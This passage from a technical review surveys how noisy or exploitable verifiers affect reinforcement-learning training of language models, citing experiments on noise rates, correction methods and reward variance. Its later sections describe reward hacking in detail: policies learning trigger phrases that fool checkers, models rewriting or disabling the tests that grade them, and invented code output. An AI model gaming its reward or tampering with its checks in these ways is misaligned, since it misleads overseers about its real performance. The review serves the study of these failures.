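| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction follows the sign of J, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up, so the claim about the end point remains a prediction. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than expected for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues think the failing model may write longer answers, which run over the length limit and score zero. Correct attempts that get cut off add false negatives, which lower J further.

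The two runs at J = 0.3 used the strict and lenient checkers from the contract example, and the policy learned less with the lenient one. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula favours the lenient checker, which has no false negatives. The formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the strict checker passes 3% of attempts and the lenient one 73%. The strict checker's lower pass rate gives a smaller σ, so the gap is 1.76 with the strict checker and 0.68 with the lenient one.

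In groups of eight, the difference is much smaller. The strict checker passes nothing in most groups, and those groups produce no update. Averaged over all possible groups, the gap is about 0.76 for the strict checker and 0.60 for the lenient one. The order reverses once the policy succeeds in more than half of its attempts, so false positives should do the most harm on hard problems, where exploration matters most.

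### Flipping whole groups or single attempts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the pattern of errors affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, sampling a group of sixteen attempts per problem. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. In their main experiment, with probability p, they flipped every test result for every attempt in a group, so J = 1 − 2p.

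The scores below are the best average test scores that the runs reached on 90 separate problems. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

Comparing best scores favors runs that were evaluated more often, so Plesner and colleagues also averaged two fixed late evaluations. By that measure, flipping up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about 2. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

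The model improved even at J = 0 because Plesner and colleagues never flipped the −0.25 penalty for an attempt without a properly marked block of code. The model could therefore still learn to format its answers.

Plesner and colleagues also compared flipping whole groups with flipping individual attempts, each with a probability of 10%. Both models scored lower with single-attempt flips. Qwen3 8B reached 0.891 with group flips and 0.864 with single-attempt flips, and GLM4 9B reached 0.900 and 0.866. However, they ran the single-attempt flips only twice for Qwen3 and once for GLM4.

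The two kinds of flip differ because of how GRPO computes advantages. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. At 10% noise, nine groups in ten push the policy the right way and one pushes it the opposite way, so the average push is 0.8 times the original. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, flipping makes them all look correct, and their advantages stay at zero.

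When rewards are flipped one attempt at a time, a group of eight wrong attempts contains at least one apparent success 57% of the time. A lone apparent success gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct attempt would. These updates average out over many groups, but each one moves the policy in a random direction. The hardest problems, which would otherwise produce no updates, therefore add noise. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra alone does not prove which kind of error is worse for the trained model.

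They also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but that test cannot show which error does more harm. They used one random draw to decide whether to mark all the wrong attempts in a group as correct, and another to decide whether to mark all the correct attempts as wrong. If only one of the two errors occurs, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the group, whichever error it was. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from small effects of the format penalty.

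Real verifiers don't make errors at random. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted the tests' results, training reached a score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the rewards it gave kept rising, which would be expected if the policy had learned to trigger the judge's errors.

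### When noise lowers the final score

Even purely random noise can make the final model worse as well as slow training, most simply when the number of training steps is fixed. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a run at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a noise-free run to reach the same point. A developer who stops both runs after the same number of steps therefore gets a worse model from the noisy one.

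The penalty for drifting away from a reference model can make the loss permanent. This is usually a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, and the reference model solves a problem with probability p₀. Without GRPO's division by σ, the best policy satisfies

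log[p / (1 − p)] = log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + J/β.

With p₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, training with a perfect verifier leads to a success rate of 86%. A verifier with J = 0.5 leads to 45%, and longer training doesn't change that. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the two balance closer to that model. Halving β would restore the 86%. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance point for GRPO.

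Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty, rewards flipped at random on single attempts, and no clipping of the probability changes. Noise lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so the set-up probably caused part of the drop.

The effect of noise also depends on the model. In another experiment in the same survey, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4 in that run, which in theory should only slow learning.

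### Correcting for known errors

An overseer who knows the error rates can undo the average effect of the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. Backward correction replaces the observed reward with

(r − a) / J.

For the MATH-500 judge, a pass becomes about 1.32 and a failure about −0.67. A correct attempt then earns 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. However, individual scores become noisier, and dividing by J adds more noise as J gets smaller. Overestimating the error rates also makes the scores noisier.

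Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It gives a passing attempt a weight of b and a failing one a weight of b − 1. The average weight is (1 − b)b + b(b − 1) = 0 for a correct attempt and ab + (1 − a)(b − 1) = −J for a wrong one. Training therefore penalizes wrong attempts on average and neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones. The expected update has the same direction as it would if training rewarded correct attempts.

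The backward correction shifts and rescales the rewards, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so applying it before GRPO computes the advantages would have no effect. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

To estimate b during training, they sent a random sample of the rule checker's rejections to a small language model and counted how many it overturned. The table gives average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks. "Rechecking" means that the small model's decisions changed the rewards directly, without forward correction.

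| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | Model judge | Rechecking | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Forward correction adds a modest 1.4 to 2.4 points to the rule checker's result, and some of that gain may come from bypassing GRPO's usual normalisation rather than from the correction. Training with the model judge gave worse results than training with the rule checker for all four models, which fits the judge's lower J on MATH-500. But it also left Llama below its untrained score, which random errors with a positive J should not cause.

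Cai and colleagues also simulated errors that depended on the format of the answer. The false-positive rate was always 20%, while the false-negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6 even though J was positive for every format, because the errors were no longer independent of the answer. Training with backward correction instead raised the score to 31.2, and with forward correction to 31.9.

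Correction also has limits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced the reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give. Forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only repairing the reference answers worked.

### Accurate scores that hardly differ

Reward models give graded scores instead of a pass or a failure. Developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model.

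Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it wrongly ranks C above B. If each answer has its own adjustable weight, the gradient for A's weight is A's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. That gradient is 0.003 under the accurate model and 0.21 under the inaccurate one, so the policy learns to prefer A about 63 times as fast under the inaccurate model.

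Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own attempts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate weight for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is faster.

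Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance without adding any information, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. An accurate model can still have low variance if it uses most of its range on answers the policy never gives. A model trained to separate fluent essays from gibberish might give every essay from a competent policy a score between 0.94 and 0.95. The same reward model could work well for training a weaker policy that still writes some gibberish.

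The proofs concern plain policy gradients. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. This should weaken the effect, but it would also amplify any random error in the scores by the same factor. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for methods that estimate the gradient from samples, including GRPO. In some of their experiments, training on a reward model with a higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

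The scores have to differ between the policy's own attempts, and the differences have to follow the intended reward. High variance alone is not enough, since a verifier that tosses a coin has the highest variance a pass–fail reward can have, but its J is 0.

### Why random rewards sometimes seem to work

Gupta and Joshi report that training on random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, even though this reasoning implies that a policy should learn nothing from them. Training on correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent exam. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

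One explanation is clipping, without which the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.9, as in the earlier example, the upper limit has no effect, while the lower limit stops the probability from being pushed below 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some downward pushes on such a token but no upward ones, and the policy does more of what it already did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which works well on these problems, so strengthening the habit could raise its score.

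Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination is consistent with the gains disappearing on AIME 2025, but it does not explain how a random reward brings out the memorised answers. Clipping could do that, so both explanations could be true.

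The third explanation is the strength of the model. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and they find gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so they do not settle the dispute.

The dispute also affects how much to trust the experiments on noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If a model can gain 21 points from random rewards, its improvement under a noisy verifier may have little to do with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend running a comparison with random rewards, using more than one family of models, and using tests published after the models' training data was collected. Rad and colleagues' run at J = 0 serves as a random-reward comparison. Their Qwen model gained only 0.6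 points in that run, so most of the 3.2 points it gained with the strict checker probably came from the checker's verdicts.

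## Reward errors the agent can learn to exploit

The results on J assume random errors, so the policy cannot change how often wrong answers are rewarded. Real verifiers often err on particular kinds of output, and a policy can learn to produce more of them. Suppose one verifier accepts any wrong answer with 2% probability. Another accepts every wrong answer containing a certain phrase, which at first appears in 2% of wrong answers. Both start with the same false-positive rate and the same J. The first verifier's rate will stay at 2% throughout training, but the second's could reach 100% if the policy learns to use the phrase every time.

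A false positive is exploitable if the policy can learn to trigger it. A policy that triggers it on purpose or by trained habit is gaming the reward, though "gaming" needs a careful definition.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking by comparing how two rewards rank policies. Write O(π) for the average observed reward of a policy π and I(π) for its average intended reward. The observed reward is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

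O(π′) > O(π) and I(π′) < I(π).

Training that moves the policy from π to π′ then raises the observed reward and lowers the intended one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (intended reward 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (intended reward 2), so the reward is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks one set of rooms above another with a higher intended reward, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

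That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only 90% of the time, earns 0.9 on both measures. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has an intended reward of 1 and an observed reward of 0, so the observed reward ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies under comparison include all those that choose actions at random, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This remains true when only policies close to the best one are compared.

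Nearly every reward in practical use is hackable by this definition, so the label doesn't predict what will happen in training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an earlier study in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that depends on the result of optimization. It starts from a reference policy, under which the observed and intended rewards must be correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition for a hackable reward as

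I(π_O) < I(π_ref),

where π_O is the best policy for the observed reward and π_ref is the reference policy. In other words, optimizing the observed reward leaves the designer worse off than before.

The second definition is less strict and can miss a lot of cheating. Suppose a model solves 20% of programming tasks before training. Afterwards it solves 30% and passes another 50% by listing the expected outputs. Its intended reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, so this doesn't count as hacking, although half of its attempts are cheats. Catching those requires a definition that applies to single attempts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as hacking if its observed reward is 1 and its intended reward is 0. That works in the paper's experiment, where an incorrect attempt can hardly pass unless the model has tampered with the problem or the test. With a noisier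 verifier, it would also count incorrect attempts that passed by luck.

### Luck, originality and settling for too little

If a verifier accepts a wrong program because of a random error, it will probably reject the program on a second check. But gaming keeps working, because something about the attempt itself causes the error.

An unusual solution is not evidence of gaming either. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes AlphaGo's developer David Silver, who recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, which was what its designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimization process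 produces both such discoveries and exploits, so an overseer who penalized everything strange would lose the discoveries along with the exploits.

A policy can also converge on a mediocre behaviour even when the reward is accurate. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries so that a search program would find better documents. The reward was a standard score for how well the first ten results were ranked. The model tended to copy the query unchanged, because the original queries already scored 0.663 on average and many sensible rewrites scored lower.

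Wang and colleagues call the model's copying of queries both reward hacking and a local optimum. The second term fits better, because the reward was the same measure they used to judge the finished model, so a copied query was rewarded only for the quality of its search results. Encouraging more exploration reduced the copying and raised the score. With a prompt that told the model to keep the query unless it found a better one, the trained model changed 51% of queries and scored 0.671. With a prompt that encouraged it to try different strategies, it changed 95% and scored 0.694. Adding a penalty of 0.02 for copying raised the share of changed queries to almost 100%, but the score fell to 0.692, perhaps because some of the original queries were already the best available.

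Exploration helped because the agent could find a legitimate behaviour that earned a higher reward. It would not help with the program that lists the ten expected outputs, because that program already earns the maximum reward.

### When the trigger pays

For a policy to learn an exploit, it must sometimes produce the trigger, and the trigger must pay better than what the policy would otherwise do. Suppose a share f of attempts contains the trigger and always passes, while the remaining attempts pass only if they are correct, which happens with probability p. If a single weight sets f through the logistic curve, the gradient of expected reward with respect to that weight is

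f(1 − f)(1 − p).

At f = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the gradient is 0.081. If the policy solves 90% of the problems without the exploit, the gradient falls to 0.009 because the trigger adds much less reward. If f is zero, the gradient is zero and the policy never learns the exploit, however much it would increase the reward.

Some triggers work only part of the time. If such a trigger works with probability s and the attempts containing it are otherwise wrong, the last factor becomes s − p, so training favours the trigger while p is below s and discourages it once p is above s.

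### Planting errors in a perfect verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how exploitable errors affect training. The task was to add three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly, and they planted errors in the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with *DAPO*, sampling four attempts at each of 64 problems per step. The table shows pass@1 on 500 separate problems.

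| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

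Rejecting a common answer format did little harm because the models learned to avoid it. Egashira and colleagues then tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost no attempt earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models started slowly but then improved at the math problems.

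Accepting near misses stopped progress early. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer, so all the attempts in a group earned the same reward and the models had nothing more to learn from. The Qwen plateaus also show less improvement than they seem to, because the untrained model scores 20.6 with ordinary sampling but 53.3 at a lower temperature.

The two planted words had very different effects because each led the models into a different habit. Models rewarded for the polite word opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly, while those rewarded for the programming word wrote code and made up its output. Training rewarded this made-up output every time, and these models lost the ability to do the sums.

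### Frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues predict such outcomes with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger. To calculate it, they score a set of attempts with the perfect checker and compute each attempt's advantage within its group. In the group of eight, the two correct attempts each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If the trigger appears in one correct attempt and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.19. If it appears in three wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

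They measured this for three-word phrases in 10,240 attempts by an untrained model, then did a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases, with that phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern. The final score is the model's true success rate at the end of training.

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
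| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

When the reward wrongly credits answers for containing a certain phrase, training ruins the model if the phrase is common and tends to appear in bad answers. A rare phrase that tends to appear in bad answers does little harm, because the model uses it even less as it learns to do the sums, before the false reward can make it common. A phrase that tends to appear in good answers becomes common along with them, even if it starts out rare. The reward then no longer depends on getting the sum right, so the model stops improving.

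Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that damage follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency, but the four runs do not support such a simple formula. In percentage points, the products are −1.7 for the collapse, −0.8 for the harmless phrase, and +3.3 and +1.1 for the two plateaus, so the final score neither rises nor falls steadily with the product. Both factors matter, but a threshold seems to separate bad habits that die out from those that take over.

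The verifier's overall error rate predicts even less about how well the trained models perform. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided errors probably taught them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Some planted errors had almost no effect because the policy could not reach the answers they rewarded. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the programming word, so its training looked the same as with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers of a certain length mostly just slowed training, because it is hard for a model to produce an answer of an exact length.

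Other errors did not yield enough reward to sustain exploitation. When the programming word worked only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited it. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but the conditional advantage comes from the perfect checker and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works, so it can't explain the result. A better explanation is the difference s − p. The models began by solving about 20% of the problems, so even a trigger that worked half the time earned more reward at first. With a perfect checker they reached about 90%, so solving problems could earn more than a 50% trigger quite early in training, but more than an 80% trigger only later.

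The same pattern of slow training, plateaus and collapse appeared in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers chose.

### Collapse under real verifiers

Verifiers can fail in the same way without being sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to approve any answer that opened like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted only of one stock opening. In another experiment, a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics problems, and five of ten runs collapsed. Most of those policies settled into submitting empty answers within about 170 steps. All ten runs used the same setup, including the verifier and starting model, so chance decided which policies found the exploit in time.

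Weak unit tests can be much less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined errors already present in the tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, instead of planting them. The original tests accepted about 15% of the attempts that a more thorough set rejected, though only about half of those attempts were wrong. The errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but performance on separate problems hardly changed, and the policy did not produce more of the wrongly accepted programs over 800 steps. Programs that pass weak tests by mistake may have too little in common for the policy to learn a single trick from them.

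### Does more exploration mean more gaming?

One argument for being wary of rewarding exploration rests on three premises, each of which holds in some experiments and fails in others. The first is that the verifier has exploits the policy can reach. The second is that exploration makes the policy try more kinds of behaviour, so it eventually tries the exploits. The third is that reinforcement then makes the exploits more common. If all three hold, more exploration leads to more gaming.

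Even when a reward can be exploited, not every policy can learn to do it. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models, tested on tasks with tools, exploited the grading scripts in between 0% and 22% of cases. Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle, in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target, along with the file that checked the answer, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

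Khalifa and colleagues then showed those six models 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model before training them again. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including some cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the total (fewer than 200). At the peak, two of the six models now cheated in 80–90% of their attempts, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never cheated. The examples also determined how the models cheated. One model that was shown the examples learned to disable the check, as they did, whereas a model that had found an exploit on its own changed the target to a number it could reach.

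The second premise, that exploration samples the exploits, follows partly from arithmetic. *DAPO* scores 8,192 attempts per round. If one attempt in 10,000 contains an exploit, a single round has a 56% chance of including it, and ten rounds almost certainly will. A bonus that made the exploit ten times as likely would lead to its discovery only a few rounds sooner. If one attempt in a billion contains the exploit, a thousand rounds have a 0.8% chance of including it, and the same bonus would raise that to about 8%. More exploration therefore makes the policy find common exploits slightly sooner and makes it much more likely to find rare ones at all. Gupta and Joshi's survey also includes an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

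An agent can also discover an exploit before it learns to make it work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models overwrite the function that tested their programs, but did not suggest doing so. Both models tried it from the first training steps, but their new tests still contained checks that their programs failed. After about ten steps they went back to writing honest solutions. After about 25 they started rewriting the tests again, this time so that the tests checked nothing, and this soon became their main strategy. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end of training, one of the models cheated 99.9% of the time when it could, and solved only 1.2% of the problems when it couldn't.

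Whether reinforcement keeps the exploits, as the third premise assumes, depends on what else earns a reward. Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because they solved so few of the problems honestly. When they replaced the hard problems with easier ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating. They also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models switched to cheating.

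Group-relative advantages help explain this. If a cheat is the only success in a group of eight, it gets an advantage of +2.65, as in the programming example. If six of the other attempts are correct and one fails, the cheat gets only +0.38, and if all seven are correct, its advantage is zero. Correct attempts therefore weaken the push towards cheating. They do not reverse it, because the cheat gets the same advantage as each correct attempt, so a cheat that is already common could still spread.

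Exploration can therefore reduce gaming if it finds honest solutions first. None of these experiments with exploitable verifiers varied only the amount of exploration, so they don't show which effect is larger. They do suggest that the danger is greatest on hard problems, which need exploration most, because honest reward is scarcest there and a successful cheat gets the largest advantage. Starting with easier problems, as on the star-shaped graphs, may also reduce the advantage of cheating.

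### What a corrupted reward cannot reveal

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showed that an agent cannot, in general, learn which rewards are false by exploring. They extended the Markov decision process so that each state has a true reward and a possibly corrupted one, and the agent sees only the second. Skalse and colleagues note that these two rewards correspond exactly to the intended and observed rewards.

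Suppose method A has an observed reward of 1 and method B has 0.6. B's reward is true, but A's could be either true or a false positive with an intended reward of 0. The agent sees the same numbers in both cases, however long it explores, so it must behave the same way in both. Always choosing A loses 0.6 per attempt if A's reward is false, and always choosing B loses 0.4 if A's reward is true. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss by choosing A 40% of the time, which loses 0.24 per attempt in either case. If the errors were random instead, repeated attempts would eventually show the difference between the methods as long as J is positive.

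Everitt and colleagues prove that if any reward could be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Knowing that corruption is rare does not help an ordinary learner much. If 1% of states falsely show the maximum reward, an agent that visits states at random spends 1% of its time in them, but an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may go to one and stay.

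The most helpful assumption is that the agent can learn about a state's reward from outside that state, for example from a person or a sensor elsewhere. If at most q sources are corrupted, reports from 2q + 1 sources are enough to determine the state's reward, because the majority must be correct. With one corrupted source, the agent needs three reports. The agent can also choose at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. This limits the loss if only a few of those states are corrupted and most of the others are good.

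The 2q + 1 rule is hard to apply to language-model judges because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis of nine leading models which found that their verdicts together were worth only about two independent votes. If five of the nine share a weakness, the majority will approve an output that exploits it.

### Effort on what the reward leaves out

A reward can accurately measure everything it covers and still make behaviour worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who divide their effort between several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the agent work harder on them, but it also means the agent forgoes some of the bonus by spending time on the others.

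Suppose a programmer is willing to work ten hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The employer needs both new features and clear documentation, and the value of the work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. With only the salary, the programmer follows a request to split the time evenly, and the work is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer adds even a small bonus per hour spent on features, the programmer spends all ten hours on them, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. In a case like this, Holmström and Milgrom show that the best contract has no bonus, even though features are easy to measure.

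The policy would learn nothing from a constant reward in training. The closest equivalent to a weak bonus is a strong KL penalty or a short training run, either of which preserves more of the policy's earlier behavior but also limits what it learns.

A policy often has a limited number of tokens. With a length penalty, a program that handles unusual inputs the tests never try, or that explains its method, earns less than a shorter one that passes the same tests. Without the penalty, both programs earn the same, so the reward doesn't discourage the careful program, but it doesn't keep the policy from drifting away from it either.

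Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), as described by Skalse and colleagues, proved that if a reward leaves out some of the features that matter, optimizing it can drive the intended reward arbitrarily low. The theorem assumes that each additional unit of a feature adds less value than the last, and that each further improvement in one feature takes more away from the others.

Gupta and Joshi's survey gives an example of this from a language-model experiment on logic puzzles. The task was to find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the label of each example and stated no rule. When the researchers used a stricter verifier that closed this loophole, the gap between the training reward and the true score stayed near zero.

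## Optimism and caution when the reward is uncertain

A reward model learns from answers that people have already compared, so its scores are least reliable for answers unlike those. An exploring policy produces many such answers. To explore efficiently, it should favour options whose value is uncertain, since they may be better than the familiar ones. But a high score for an unfamiliar answer may be an error that training will reinforce, so protecting against gaming means avoiding these same options.

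Suppose option A has an estimated reward of 0.60, give or take 0.05, and option B has 0.50, give or take 0.30. An optimistic agent compares the tops of the ranges, 0.65 and 0.80, and picks B, while a pessimistic agent compares the bottoms, 0.55 and 0.20, and picks A.

### When a label will follow

Which of them does better depends on what happens after the choice. Say that A is worth exactly 0.60 and that B is equally likely to be worth 0.80 or 0.20. The agent will make N attempts in all. If it starts with B, a person labels the results after m attempts and reveals what B is worth. From then on the agent uses the better option, which is worth 0.80 half the time and 0.60 otherwise, or 0.70 on average. Starting with B therefore earns 0.50m + 0.70(N − m), while staying with A earns 0.60N. The difference is

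0.10N − 0.20m.

With 100 attempts, B is worth trying if the label arrives before the fiftieth attempt. If it arrives right after the first, the agent gains 9.8 on average. If it never arrives, m equals N and the agent loses 10.

A frozen reward model provides no new evidence about B, because it gives B the same score on the hundredth attempt as on the first. An optimist who adds 0.30 to that score for uncertainty therefore never finds out whether B deserved it. This suggests that optimism is appropriate where new trusted evidence will arrive, and caution elsewhere.

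In the example so far, caution isn't needed, because an agent that simply followed the estimates would also pick A. Caution becomes necessary because training searches for high scores. Suppose the policy can also choose among 20 unfamiliar options, each worth 0.50, and that the frozen model scores each one with its own fixed error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.30. The highest of the 20 scores averages 1.06, so the policy switches from A to a worse option. Subtracting k standard deviations from every score gives A the highest score again, on average, only if k is above about 1.8. The more widely a policy explores under a frozen reward model, the more caution it needs. With 1,000 unfamiliar options, the highest score averages 1.47 and k has to be above about 3.5.

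### Optimism in learning from preferences

Developers often collect labels as comparisons between two answers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic curve. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a fact about the KL penalty: with strength β and reference policy π_ref, the best policy π satisfies

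r(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + constant.

The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer, and DPO adjusts them until the implied rewards explain the comparisons.

In the online version of DPO, the current policy generates both answers, someone labels them, and training continues. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can be very slow. In their example, there are only two possible answers and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. For up to ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, there is a fixed chance that every policy so far falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005. Passive exploration can therefore be slowest when a developer most needs the policy to discover new answers, because moving far from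 the reference requires a small β.

Their method, XPO, compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy in each round. It then minimises

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹᵢ),

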